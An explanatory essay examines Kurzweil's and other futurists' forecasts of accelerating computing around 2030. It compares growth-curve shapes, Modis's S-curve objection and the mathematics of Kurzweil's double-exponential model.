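# Kurzweil's computing curve, the predicted bend around 2030 and the self-improving machine

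## The forecasts and the charts behind them

Futurists use the word "Singularity" for a coming period in which technology changes so fast that human life no longer resembles what came before. The idea won a following in the 1990s and early 2000s, when several computer scientists and philosophers argued that this period was only a few decades away. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that recognize text and speech. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought at different dates in the twentieth century, then extended the curve past the estimated power of a human brain. He and others expected machines of human ability by about 2030 and thought these machines would go on to design better ones.

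Predictions of this kind are older than the electronic computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 drew up a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in conversation of an approaching "singularity" in human history, and in 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, was the first to assert in print that a technological singularity was inevitable. The forecasters of the 1990s used a century of measurements of computing machines instead of coal data, and plotted them on a particular kind of chart.

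### How to read the charts

Suppose that $1,000 buys a machine that performs one million calculations per second, and that the speed doubles every two years. After twenty years, or ten doublings, the same money buys about a billion calculations per second. After forty years it buys about a trillion. On a chart of these forty years that is ten centimeters high and has an ordinary vertical axis, the point for year twenty lies a tenth of a millimeter above the bottom. Almost all of the visible rise falls in the last few years, so a reader could easily mistake steady growth of 41 percent a year for a sudden change.

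A logarithmic plot removes the illusion. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal factors, so the step from a million to a billion is as tall as the step from a billion to a trillion, and the point for year twenty lies halfway up. Growth at a constant percentage rate, or exponential growth, appears as a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is two years in this example. If the doubling time falls to one year, the line becomes twice as steep. If it keeps shrinking, the line curves upward. An upward curve on a logarithmic plot means that growth is faster than exponential. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained this beneath a chart of his own in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

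Kurzweil and Moravec both plotted price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjustment for inflation. Kurzweil's unit is calculations per second (cps) per $1,000. By this measure, a $3,000 computer that performs six million calculations per second rates the same as a $1,000 computer that performs two million.

People often call any trend of this sort Moore's law, though Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made a narrower claim. He noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. His claim was about the number of components on a chip, not their speed or price. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, complained that it was unclear what the law said would double, or how quickly. He proposed restating it as exponential growth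 in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find ways to raise computing power other than shrinking transistors. In a postscript of 2000 he added that designers were increasingly using many processors in parallel. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much computing a given sum will buy, however fast each processor is.

The two measures moved together for a long time. Kurzweil explained that electrons in a smaller circuit have less distance to travel, so the circuit also runs faster. Twice as many transistors at twice the speed make a fourfold gain every two years, which is the same as doubling every year. If circuits stop getting faster, Moore's law alone yields only a doubling every two years.

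Kurzweil's chart plots 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 census. He drew it on a logarithmic axis and was surprised that the points did not lie on a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Moravec found a similar pattern in some 150 machines. His chart shows a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so the doubling time was about four years before 1940 and two years after it. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and thought it was down to 12 months in the late 1990s.

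Kurzweil also denied that the trend depended on the microchip. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain it, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. In his account, each technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, and another takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

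Kurzweil (2024) later described the data more modestly in *The Singularity is Nearer*. His new chart covers 1939 to 2023, and he called the trend a "roughly straight line" on the logarithmic scale, with a doubling about every sixteen months. The new chart leaves out the mechanical calculators, so the two charts cover different sets of machines. Still, sixteen months is longer than the twelve he reported in 2001, and a curve that bends upward should have produced a shorter doubling time by then.

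### Who forecast what

In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) reasoned from the steady progress of hardware that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons compute much more than most researchers believed. The hardware of 1992 might then have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further improvement required.

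Moravec considered the narrower question of cost. He thought the biggest supercomputers would have the power of a brain within a decade, but he saw no reason for anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. Human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which at the current pace would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his own forecast changed. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to a hundred trillion and lowered the price to $1,000. The new target was a hundred times harder in price-performance, but his forecast was again about 2030. He explained that computing costs had begun to fall faster than he had assumed. His revision suggests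 that a large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only a few years, as exponential growth implies. It also raises doubt about how firmly the data fixed the date, since two such different calculations gave about the same result.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he outlined the case for its arrival in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2024, depending on how much computing a brain does and how fast hardware improved. Neuroscience might supply the principles for the software in about fifteen years, a figure he called a wild guess. He did not trust Moore's law more than about fifteen years ahead. A 2008 postscript suggests that readers nonetheless took the paper for a prediction.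 In it, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than one half.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was a critic who feared these technologies. In a 2000 article for *Wired*, which Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes, he wrote that progress in molecular electronics should keep up the pace of Moore's law for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, manufacturers would probably be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold gain is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months over thirty years, so Joy's forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with no upward curve.

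Kurzweil gave the most dates. In the list that accompanies his 2001 model, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023, although the text of the same essay has personal computers reaching that point around 2020. By 2030, the same money buys the power of about a thousand brains. These dates are for brain equivalence, when a computer performs as many calculations per second as a brain is estimated to perform. Reaching that speed would not necessarily make the computer intelligent. Kurzweil dated human-level ability separately, predicting in his 1999 book that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text cannot tell the machine from a person. He still held to 2029 a quarter of a century later.

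| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level hardware for about $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence (the case for it) | By about 2033 |
| Joy, 2000, in Princeton Info | Machines a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Brain equivalence for $1,000 | About 2023 |
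| Kurzweil, 1999, repeated 2005 and 2024 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, repeated 2024 | The Singularity | About 2045 |

Most of the dates are close to 2030, but they refer to different events. Moravec and Joy were writing about hardware, Vinge and Bostrom about minds that surpass ours, and Kurzweil about machines matching us in 2029. Summarizing these forecasts as "the futurists said 2030" merges a price, a speed, a test and an upper limit into one prediction.

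The forecasters did not reach their dates independently, since they all extrapolated the same fall in the cost of computing. Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's power from Moravec, and Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of names suggests. Moravec's date is when the extended trend reaches a level he had chosen beforehand, and Joy reached his by projecting thirty years of growth at the usual rate. None of the forecasters had found a feature of the data that falls in 2030.

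### Why Kurzweil waits until 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) placed the Singularity well after the arrival of human-level machines and denied that the early 2030s would qualify. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the forecasting project AI Impacts, reconstructs his calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps). The world would by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would together perform at least 10²⁶ cps. This is about equal to Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined, but he held that even adding this much computing every year would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's production would exceed the capacity of all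 human brains a billionfold. He dates the Singularity to that point.

AI Impacts found no reason in the argument for setting the threshold at a billionfold surplus of intelligence, rather than at a doubling of the world's total. A billionfold surplus may be an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened, but it does not establish the year in which the change would occur.

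The calculation also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, price-performance would have to double about every six months. At one doubling a year, the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001, the same increase would take thirty years and end in the early 2060s. At one doubling every sixteen months, the pace he gave in 2024, it would take forty years, but he kept the date of 2045 in the later book.

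### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Part of the confusion over dates comes from the word "singularity", for which Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Some writers use it for the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of the popular idea. In another meaning, progress becomes literally infinite at a finite date, a view for which Sandberg found few if any supporters. He judged that most usage falls into three groups, the same division that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had drawn in a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

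Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean accelerating change. In his view, technology provides the tools for making better technology, so change speeds up, along curves smooth enough to forecast dates from. Yudkowsky also lists the futurist John Smart under this meaning. In 2001 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The change is a rupture only from an observer's perspective. Kurzweil has said repeatedly that growth rates stay finite and that the mathematics contains no break, and in 2024 he called the word "Singularity" a metaphor.

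Vinge uses "Singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. People forecast the future with models built on human behavior, and those models are worthless once something smarter than people is making the decisions. Vinge observed that science-fiction writers were the first to notice, when they felt "an opaque wall across the future" where they used to set their stories. Later authors usually call this the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the Singularity that its writer had posted online for criticism, pointed out that Vinge's 1993 article mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge that prediction fails. He thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, and has written several books about it.

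The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky holds this view and compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Self-improvement runs away if each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This account does not require a smooth curve, and the starting date depends on when someone builds the first sufficiently capable machine.

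The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but, as Yudkowsky showed, contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099. But if Vinge is right, nobody can know what such machines will do, and if Good is right, they will speed up progress so much that the forecast will be far too slow. Writers on the subject still mix the meanings freely. Sandberg noticed several in Vinge's own essay, and Kurzweil, after writing at length about smooth curves, asks his readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who make themselves more intelligent still.

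The expected shape of a price-performance chart around 2030 depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. Under Kurzweil's accelerating change, the line should steepen gradually, with no distinct change in 2030. Under an intelligence explosion, it should turn sharply once machines do the designing, whenever that happens. Vinge's horizon implies nothing about the line's shape.

### The chain of premises

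Anyone who expects computing to take off around 2030 because machines will by then be improving themselves has borrowed from more than one of these traditions. Laid out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. The curve bends upward: computing per dollar grows at a rising percentage rate.
2. Hardware reaches the brain's level at a price that researchers and companies can afford.
3. Software follows, so that machines with the brain's computing power acquire human abilities soon afterward.
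4. Machines take over research, including the research that produces better machines.
5. Progress runs away, because each round of improvement makes the next one come faster.

Much of the literature defends the first two premises at length and moves quickly over the others, perhaps because anyone can plot hardware progress. Yet those two mainly determine the timing. If price-performance had doubled every two years since 1950, affordable brain equivalence would still arrive, only later. The third premise needs evidence of its own. Kurzweil granted that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and Vinge expected so many false starts in software that thinking machines would appear only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. The sharp turn depends on the last two premises. One could hold without the other, since machines might one day do all the research while each further gain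 still became harder to achieve than the one before.

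## What would count as a bend in the curve

Several kinds of growth bend upward on a logarithmic plot, and they lead to very different expectations for 2030, so anyone who expects a bend around then has to say which kind they mean.

People often loosely call such a turn an "inflection". In mathematics, a curve has an inflection point where it stops bending one way and starts bending the other, for example where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Almost everyone who predicts an inflection in computing means instead that the line on a logarithmic plot will get steeper, perhaps suddenly. None of the five shapes below has an inflection point on a logarithmic plot, though the S-curve has one on an ordinary axis, where its growth starts to slow.

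### Five shapes

In the formulas, x is computing speed per dollar, t is the date in years, A is a constant that sets the starting level, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z.

Exponential growth has the formula x = A·exp(rt), where r is the growth rate. The doubling time, 0.693/r, is constant, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

In double exponential growth, x = A·exp(B·exp(ct)), the growth rate grows at the constant rate c. The line on a logarithmic plot gets steeper by the same percentage every year but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil favors this shape for computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small arms, sets out two milder upward curves before this one. The growth rate rises in a straight line in the first, as the square of time in the second, and exponentially in the third, which follows Kurzweil.

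Hyperbolic growth has the formula x = A/(T − t)^k. Its doubling time shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date T, where the logarithmic plot turns vertical. No physical quantity can become infinite, so real growth has to leave the hyperbola before T. As Sandberg recounts, several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted the historical figures for human population well, but population has not followed it since 1970.

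A broken line consists of two exponentials that meet at a date b. It follows x = A·exp(rt) up to b and x = A·exp(rb + s(t − b)) afterward, where s is the new growth rate. On a logarithmic plot, it appears as two straight segments that meet at a corner, the break in trend. The economist Robin Hanson described the world economy in roughly this way. In Sandberg's summary, Hanson fitted estimates of two million years of output with three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fitted the same estimates less well. Each changeover took less time than one doubling under the old mode, so fairly sharp corners have precedents. The computer scientist Jim Gray drew the history of computing per dollar as three such segments in *What Next?*.

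The S-curve levels off. Its most common version, the logistic, is x = M/(1 + exp(−r(t − m))), where M is the ceiling and m is the date at which growth reaches half of it. On an ordinary axis the curve looks like a stretched S with its inflection point at m. On a logarithmic plot it starts as a nearly straight line, then bends until it is flat. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), technology forecasters use S-curves more than any other growth curve.

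### A worked example

Suppose all five curves start at a value of 1 in the year 2000, with a doubling time of two years. The exponential doubles fifteen times by 2030 and grows about 33,000-fold.

If the hyperbola turns vertical in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, its growth rate in year t is k/(2045 − t). A two-year doubling time in 2000 means a growth rate of 0.347 per year, so k is 45 times 0.347, or about 15.6. By 2030 the time remaining has shrunk from 45 years to 15, so the hyperbola has grown by a factor of 3 to the power 15.6, about 28 million, and doubles every eight months.

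The remaining curves each need one more assumption. The growth rate of the double exponential doubles every thirty years, which brings its doubling time down to one year by 2030. The broken line follows the exponential until 2030 and then doubles every six months. The S-curve has a ceiling of one million.

| Shape | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.7 | 32 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 1 million |
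| Double exponential | 6.3 | 49 | 6,700 | 3.3 million | 8 billion |
| Hyperbola, vertical in 2045 | 6.3 | 50 | 9,600 | 28 million | 760 trillion |
| Line that breaks in 2030 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 34 billion |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million | 5.7 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 510,000 |

After five years, the hyperbola is 11 percent ahead of the exponential. After ten years it is 57 percent ahead, which is about sixteen months of growth at the original pace. On a logarithmic chart ten centimeters high that just fits the hyperbola's growth to 2030, the two points for 2010 would be less than three millimeters apart. A forecaster could easily miss a gap that small in data from machines that differ in price, purpose and measured speed.

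Telling the two upward curves apart is even harder. The double exponential and the hyperbola differ by 2 percent in 2010 and by a factor of nearly 100,000 in 2040. In 2045 the hyperbola becomes infinite, while the double exponential remains finite. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) had the same difficulty with real measurements in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Their fitted curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge sharply afterward.

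The broken line is the extreme case because it matches the exponential exactly until 2030, so no measurement made before then could reveal the coming corner. Anyone who predicts a corner has to get its date from another source, such as a theory about when machines will take over research. In 2030 the S-curve is only 3 percent below the exponential, although it will reach half its ceiling ten years later and then flatten.

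### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil often describes the present as a turning point. He defines the "knee of the curve" as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", and says the trend becomes explosive soon afterward. In 2005 he thought that both information technology and the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another were beginning to reach the knee. He marked the knee on a chart with a linear vertical axis.

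An exponential has no knee at any fixed date. If a reader sees the knee where the line has climbed a tenth of the way up the chart, the exponential in the example has its knee in 2013 on a chart that ends in 2020, and in 2023 on one that ends in 2030. The curve takes 6.6 years to grow tenfold, so the knee is always 6.6 years before the right-hand edge, and someone who redraws the chart every year will always find that it has recently passed. On a logarithmic plot, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

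A double exponential has the same problem. On a logarithmic plot it appears as an exponential curve, so it also seems to have a corner, and that corner moves when the scale changes.

Kurzweil illustrates the knee with a parable about a lake. The owner sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes on vacation for a few weeks. In that time the pads double seven times, cover the lake, and kill the fish. The pads multiply at the same rate throughout, so the size of the lake determines when the danger arrives. If computing has a knee in this sense, it must also come from something outside the curve, such as the computing power of a brain. The parable is also awkward for Kurzweil, because lily pads stop spreading once they have covered the lake.

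### Is the Singularity always near?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the Singularity on the grounds that an exponential curve has no knee. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from his online book in progress, The Technium, he pointed out that on an ordinary axis an exponential looks almost vertical wherever the chart ends. In one of the plots he reproduced, by Philip Winston, progress seems to shoot straight up thirty years into the future. When Winston extended the curve by another ten years, the part that had looked vertical became nearly flat, and a new vertical stretch appeared at the end. Kelly concluded that people at any point in history could have drawn such a chart and decided that the Singularity was about to happen.

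Kelly also used Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which has logarithmic scales on both axes. It plots major events in evolution and technology by how long ago they happened and by how much time passed before the next one. The points lie along a straight line that stops about thirty years before the present.

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, had already extended this line in the Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Major inventions were several thousand years apart ten thousand years ago and a few decades apart a century ago. Drum continued the line to the month before he wrote and found that they should be about a week apart. He asked why the Singularity had not already arrived.

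Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He said that extending a line on such a chart is invalid, because a logarithmic time axis counts backward from the present and cannot show the future. A forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and must also check that new technologies can keep the growth going. He meant the chart to show only that change had sped up in the past.

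Kurzweil is right about the chart. In Drum's figures, the gap between inventions is always very roughly a quarter of the time from those inventions to the present. Gaps that follow this rule must shrink to nothing at the present. They describe a hyperbola that becomes vertical at date T, which is the day someone draws the chart. An observer in 1800 would have found a Singularity in 1800 for the same reason. Moving T from 2005 to 2045 would barely shift any points except the most recent, since forty years is very little on a scale of thousands or millions of years. Drum's weekly inventions therefore don't refute Kurzweil's forecast, but the chart doesn't support a date of 2030 or 2045 either.

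Kurzweil conceded most of Kelly's point, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. But he held that the level the curve has reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings that looked identical on a logarithmic plot took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world.

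This is a good answer, but it means that someone must first choose a level on grounds other than the curve, as with Moravec's forecast, and then use the curve to estimate when that level will be reached. An observer could not have learned from the Arpanet's growth curve that 10 million nodes would matter to everyone and 10,000 would not.

Kelly's argument also has a gap, because it covers only smooth curves. When he republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that the rules of a system can change abruptly while the underlying quantity grows steadily, as in a phase transition. Kelly agreed, admitting that he had conflated such a transition with an intelligence explosion, and added that such a transition could happen any day. If it made computers improve faster, the result would be a broken line, and the smoothness of earlier growth would be no evidence against it.

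### Modis and the ceiling

Unlike Kelly, the physicist Theodore Modis questioned whether exponential growth would continue. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that growth in nature always turns out to follow an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply in proportion to both their number and the room left, so their growth looks exponential while there is plenty of room. A long record of exponential growth in computing is therefore no evidence that the growth has no limit.

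Modis then tried to estimate how far away the ceiling is. When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, and he thought most readers would agree that nobody could still confuse the two. The ceiling is then about seven times the current level. To set an upper limit on the distance, he argued that a process cannot have a serious impact on society before it has achieved a tenth of its final growth, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by rabbits.

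He took the knee in Kurzweil's curve to be the moment when a growing trend starts to have such an impact, and acknowledged that this definition is subjective. Using American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, he placed the knee at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. He concluded that a trend at its knee has a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase ahead of it. For transistors he allowed no more than eightfold, because Moore expected three more generations of chips. A year earlier, in *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) had put the remaining growth of any such trend at a factor of 7 to 10.

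The mathematics gives only a minimum for how much growth remains. A trend that shows no sign of slowing could be at a tenth of its ceiling or a millionth. In the worked example, the S-curve is within 3 percent of the exponential in 2030 and will still grow more than thirtyfold.

The maximum depends on the rule about social impact and on three cases. One of these, the transistor count, was the trend in dispute, and Modis constrained its fitted curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. For world population, the result depends heavily on which years are included. The S-curve he fitted to the years since 1900 is already flattening, but the one he fitted to the years since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700. He warned that this ceiling was very uncertain.

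*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* ends with Kurzweil's reply. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but repeated that another takes over in time to keep overall growth exponential. He said Modis had picked the wrong quantities and that the one that matters is price-performance. Transistor counts belong to a single technology, the number of internet users obviously has a limit, and car accidents and AIDS cases have nothing to do with computing. Kurzweil also denied that he expected exponential growth to last forever. He estimated that the physics of computation leaves room for improvement by a factor of trillions, about as much as computers had already achieved.

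Other technologies have formed chains of this kind. *Big and Small* (2010) describes particle accelerators, where each design improved exponentially until it hit a ceiling and another design replaced it. Together, the designs raised particle energy exponentially, by ten-billionfold in sixty years. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a larger body of evidence and concludes that a technology's record can look like an S-curve over short periods, but that the pattern does not hold over the long term. One researcher saw improvement in the equipment that prints circuits onto chips level off, but the slowdown turned out to be temporary.

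Modis had studied such chains, and he answers that the chain as a whole also follows an S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves. Each set of waves formed one large S-curve. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, yet he accepts that physics sets a final limit, so their disagreement is about how far away the ceiling is. At one doubling every two years, a fourteenfold increase takes less than eight years and a trillionfold increase takes eighty. Neither argument settles the matter, because nature fixed the number of stable elements in advance and engineers may never get close to Kurzweil's physical limit.

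Modis has offered a test based on 28 major turning points he had dated since the Big Bang, to which he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), he reported that the exponential had predicted new turning points in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had occurred, while the S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. But the test depends on a judgment about what counts as a turning point, and it concerns the pace of change in general, not the price of computing.

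Price-performance is a better test. If a dollar now buys more than fourteen times as many calculations per second as it did in 2012, Modis's ceiling was too low for the quantity Kurzweil cares about. A longer doubling time would also suggest a bend. On an S-curve, a doubling time that starts at two years lengthens to only 2.3 years at 13 percent of the ceiling and to four years at the halfway point. A lull between two technologies would have much the same effect, so the record has to be long enough to include a change from one technology to the next.

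The speed at which technologies replace one another is a poor guide, because Kurzweil takes faster replacement as a sign of acceleration, while Modis thinks it can be a sign of exhaustion. Modis imagines a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker can infer from this that the technology is about 87 percent used up. Measuring how much each technology adds before it levels off would be more informative, because Kurzweil expects each one to be more powerful than the last, while in Modis's account the gains shrink as the ceiling approaches.

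## Kurzweil's formula for the growth of computing

Kurzweil supported his upward curve with a chart and a small mathematical model of why computing should improve this way. The model appeared first in a sidebar to the 2001 essay and then in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It has only a few parts, so it is easy to see what the upward bend depends on.

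### Knowledge and computing power

V stands for the "velocity" of computation, meaning speed per dollar, and W for "world knowledge", meaning what people know about designing and building computers. The letters c1, c2 and so on are constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

- V = c1·W. Twice the knowledge gives twice the speed per dollar.
- dW/dt = c2·V. Twice the speed adds new knowledge twice as fast, because engineers use computers to design computers.

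Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, like savings at compound interest, and the solution is W = W0·exp(c1·c2·t). Since V is proportional to W, speed per dollar also grows exponentially and forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Kurzweil calls this "a regular Moore's Law".

These equations have no term for people and attribute all new knowledge to computing power, even in the decades when engineers designed circuits with pencil and paper. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived the same straight line from nearly the opposite assumption. In his version, a constant number of people, working without help from computers, add to knowledge at a steady pace, and each addition multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. Speed then grows exponentially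 without any feedback from computers. A straight line on the chart is therefore no evidence that better computers were speeding up the design of their successors.

### Adding money

To get a line that bends upward, Kurzweil adds a third quantity, N, the resources that the world spends on computation. He assumes that N grows exponentially, N = c3·exp(c4·t), and that new knowledge depends on the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by speed per dollar:

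dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·exp(c4·t)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows what has changed. The growth rate of knowledge used to be the constant c1·c2, and it is now c1·c2·N. If spending doubles, the growth rate doubles. The slope of the logarithmic plot therefore rises exponentially along with spending, and adding up the slope over time gives

W = W0·exp((c1·c2·c3/c4)·exp(c4·t)),

which is a double exponential. W0 is no longer the knowledge at time zero here, but the level from which knowledge started in the distant past.

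That is the solution in the appendix. The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but solves them incorrectly. With the constants simplified, its result has the form V = A·(C^(at))^(bt). Multiplying the exponents gives A·C^(abt²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year rather than by the same percentage, so it is not the double exponential the essay describes.

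The error did not affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a separate equation fitted to data, which is a true double exponential. Using the faulty formula would have mattered. A curve of the t-squared kind that matches the fitted equation's value in 2000 and its growth rates in 1900 and 2000 is lower than that equation by a factor of about six in 2030 and about 250 in 2049.

In both versions of the model, Kurzweil first reports that the growth rate has been rising and then adds spending to explain it. He therefore designed the model to reproduce the bend, so the bend cannot also count as a successful prediction.

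### The fitted equation

For actual machines, Kurzweil gives the following equation, where S is price-performance in cps per $1,000:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

He writes the 3.4 as 20.40/6.00. The year 2030 is 130 years after 1900, and dividing 130 by 100 gives 1.3. 3.4 to the power 1.3 is 4.91, six times that is 29.4, and subtracting 11 leaves 18.4. The equation puts $1,000 of computing in 2030 at 10 to the power 18.4, or nearly three billion billion, calculations per second. The doubling times below come from the slope of the curve in each year.

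| Year | log₁₀ of cps per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 4.1 |
| 1925 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 12.1 | 1.07 |
| 2020 | 15.1 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 0.89 |
| 2030 | 18.4 | 0.84 |
| 2049 | 26.2 | 0.66 |

The equation agrees fairly well with the doubling times Kurzweil reported in words. It gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, where he said three, and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, where he said two. For his own time, it gives slower growth than he described, since it does not reach one doubling a year until 2015.

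The curve bends gradually, with no special change in 2030. The doubling time shortens by 19 days between 2025 and 2030 and by 18 days in the five years after that. The growth rate rises by 1.2 percent of itself every year, in 1910 as in 2030, and takes 57 years to double. The equation has no term for what computers can do, so it would give the same values whether or not a machine as capable as a human engineer started work in 2029.

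Kurzweil reads his dates for brain-level computing off this curve. He predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049, and that one cent will buy the power of one brain around 2037. The 2001 essay puts a brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps and the appendix puts it at 10¹⁶, but both give 2023 because halving the target moves the date by only eleven months.

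Some of the round numbers in his prose do not follow from the equation. The essay says that $1,000 will match about a thousand brains by 2030, but the equation gives about 140 and reaches a thousand in 2032. The gap is wider for the Singularity. His argument for 2045 relies on a billionfold rise, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps, in little more than a decade. In the equation, that rise takes 23 years, starting around 2026, and the total is still about fortyfold short of 10²⁶ in 2045.

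### The hundredfold discount

For the part of the curve from 2000 on, Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly perform the calculations of neural networks, programs loosely modeled on the connections between brain cells. He expected these calculations to cost at most a hundredth as much as those of an ordinary processor such as a Pentium, particularly on chips that combined digital control with analog circuits, as he thought the brain does. He estimated that this saving equaled about six years of progress at the 2001 pace, and fewer years later on.

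A hundredfold discount that begins in 2000 should produce a hundredfold jump in the curve, but the equation runs smoothly from the ordinary calculations of the twentieth century to the cheaper ones of the twenty-first. Part of the growth it shows after 2000 therefore comes from a change in what is counted. If ordinary calculations lie a hundredfold below the curve, then it would be 2029, instead of 2023, when $1,000 buys enough of them to match Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain.

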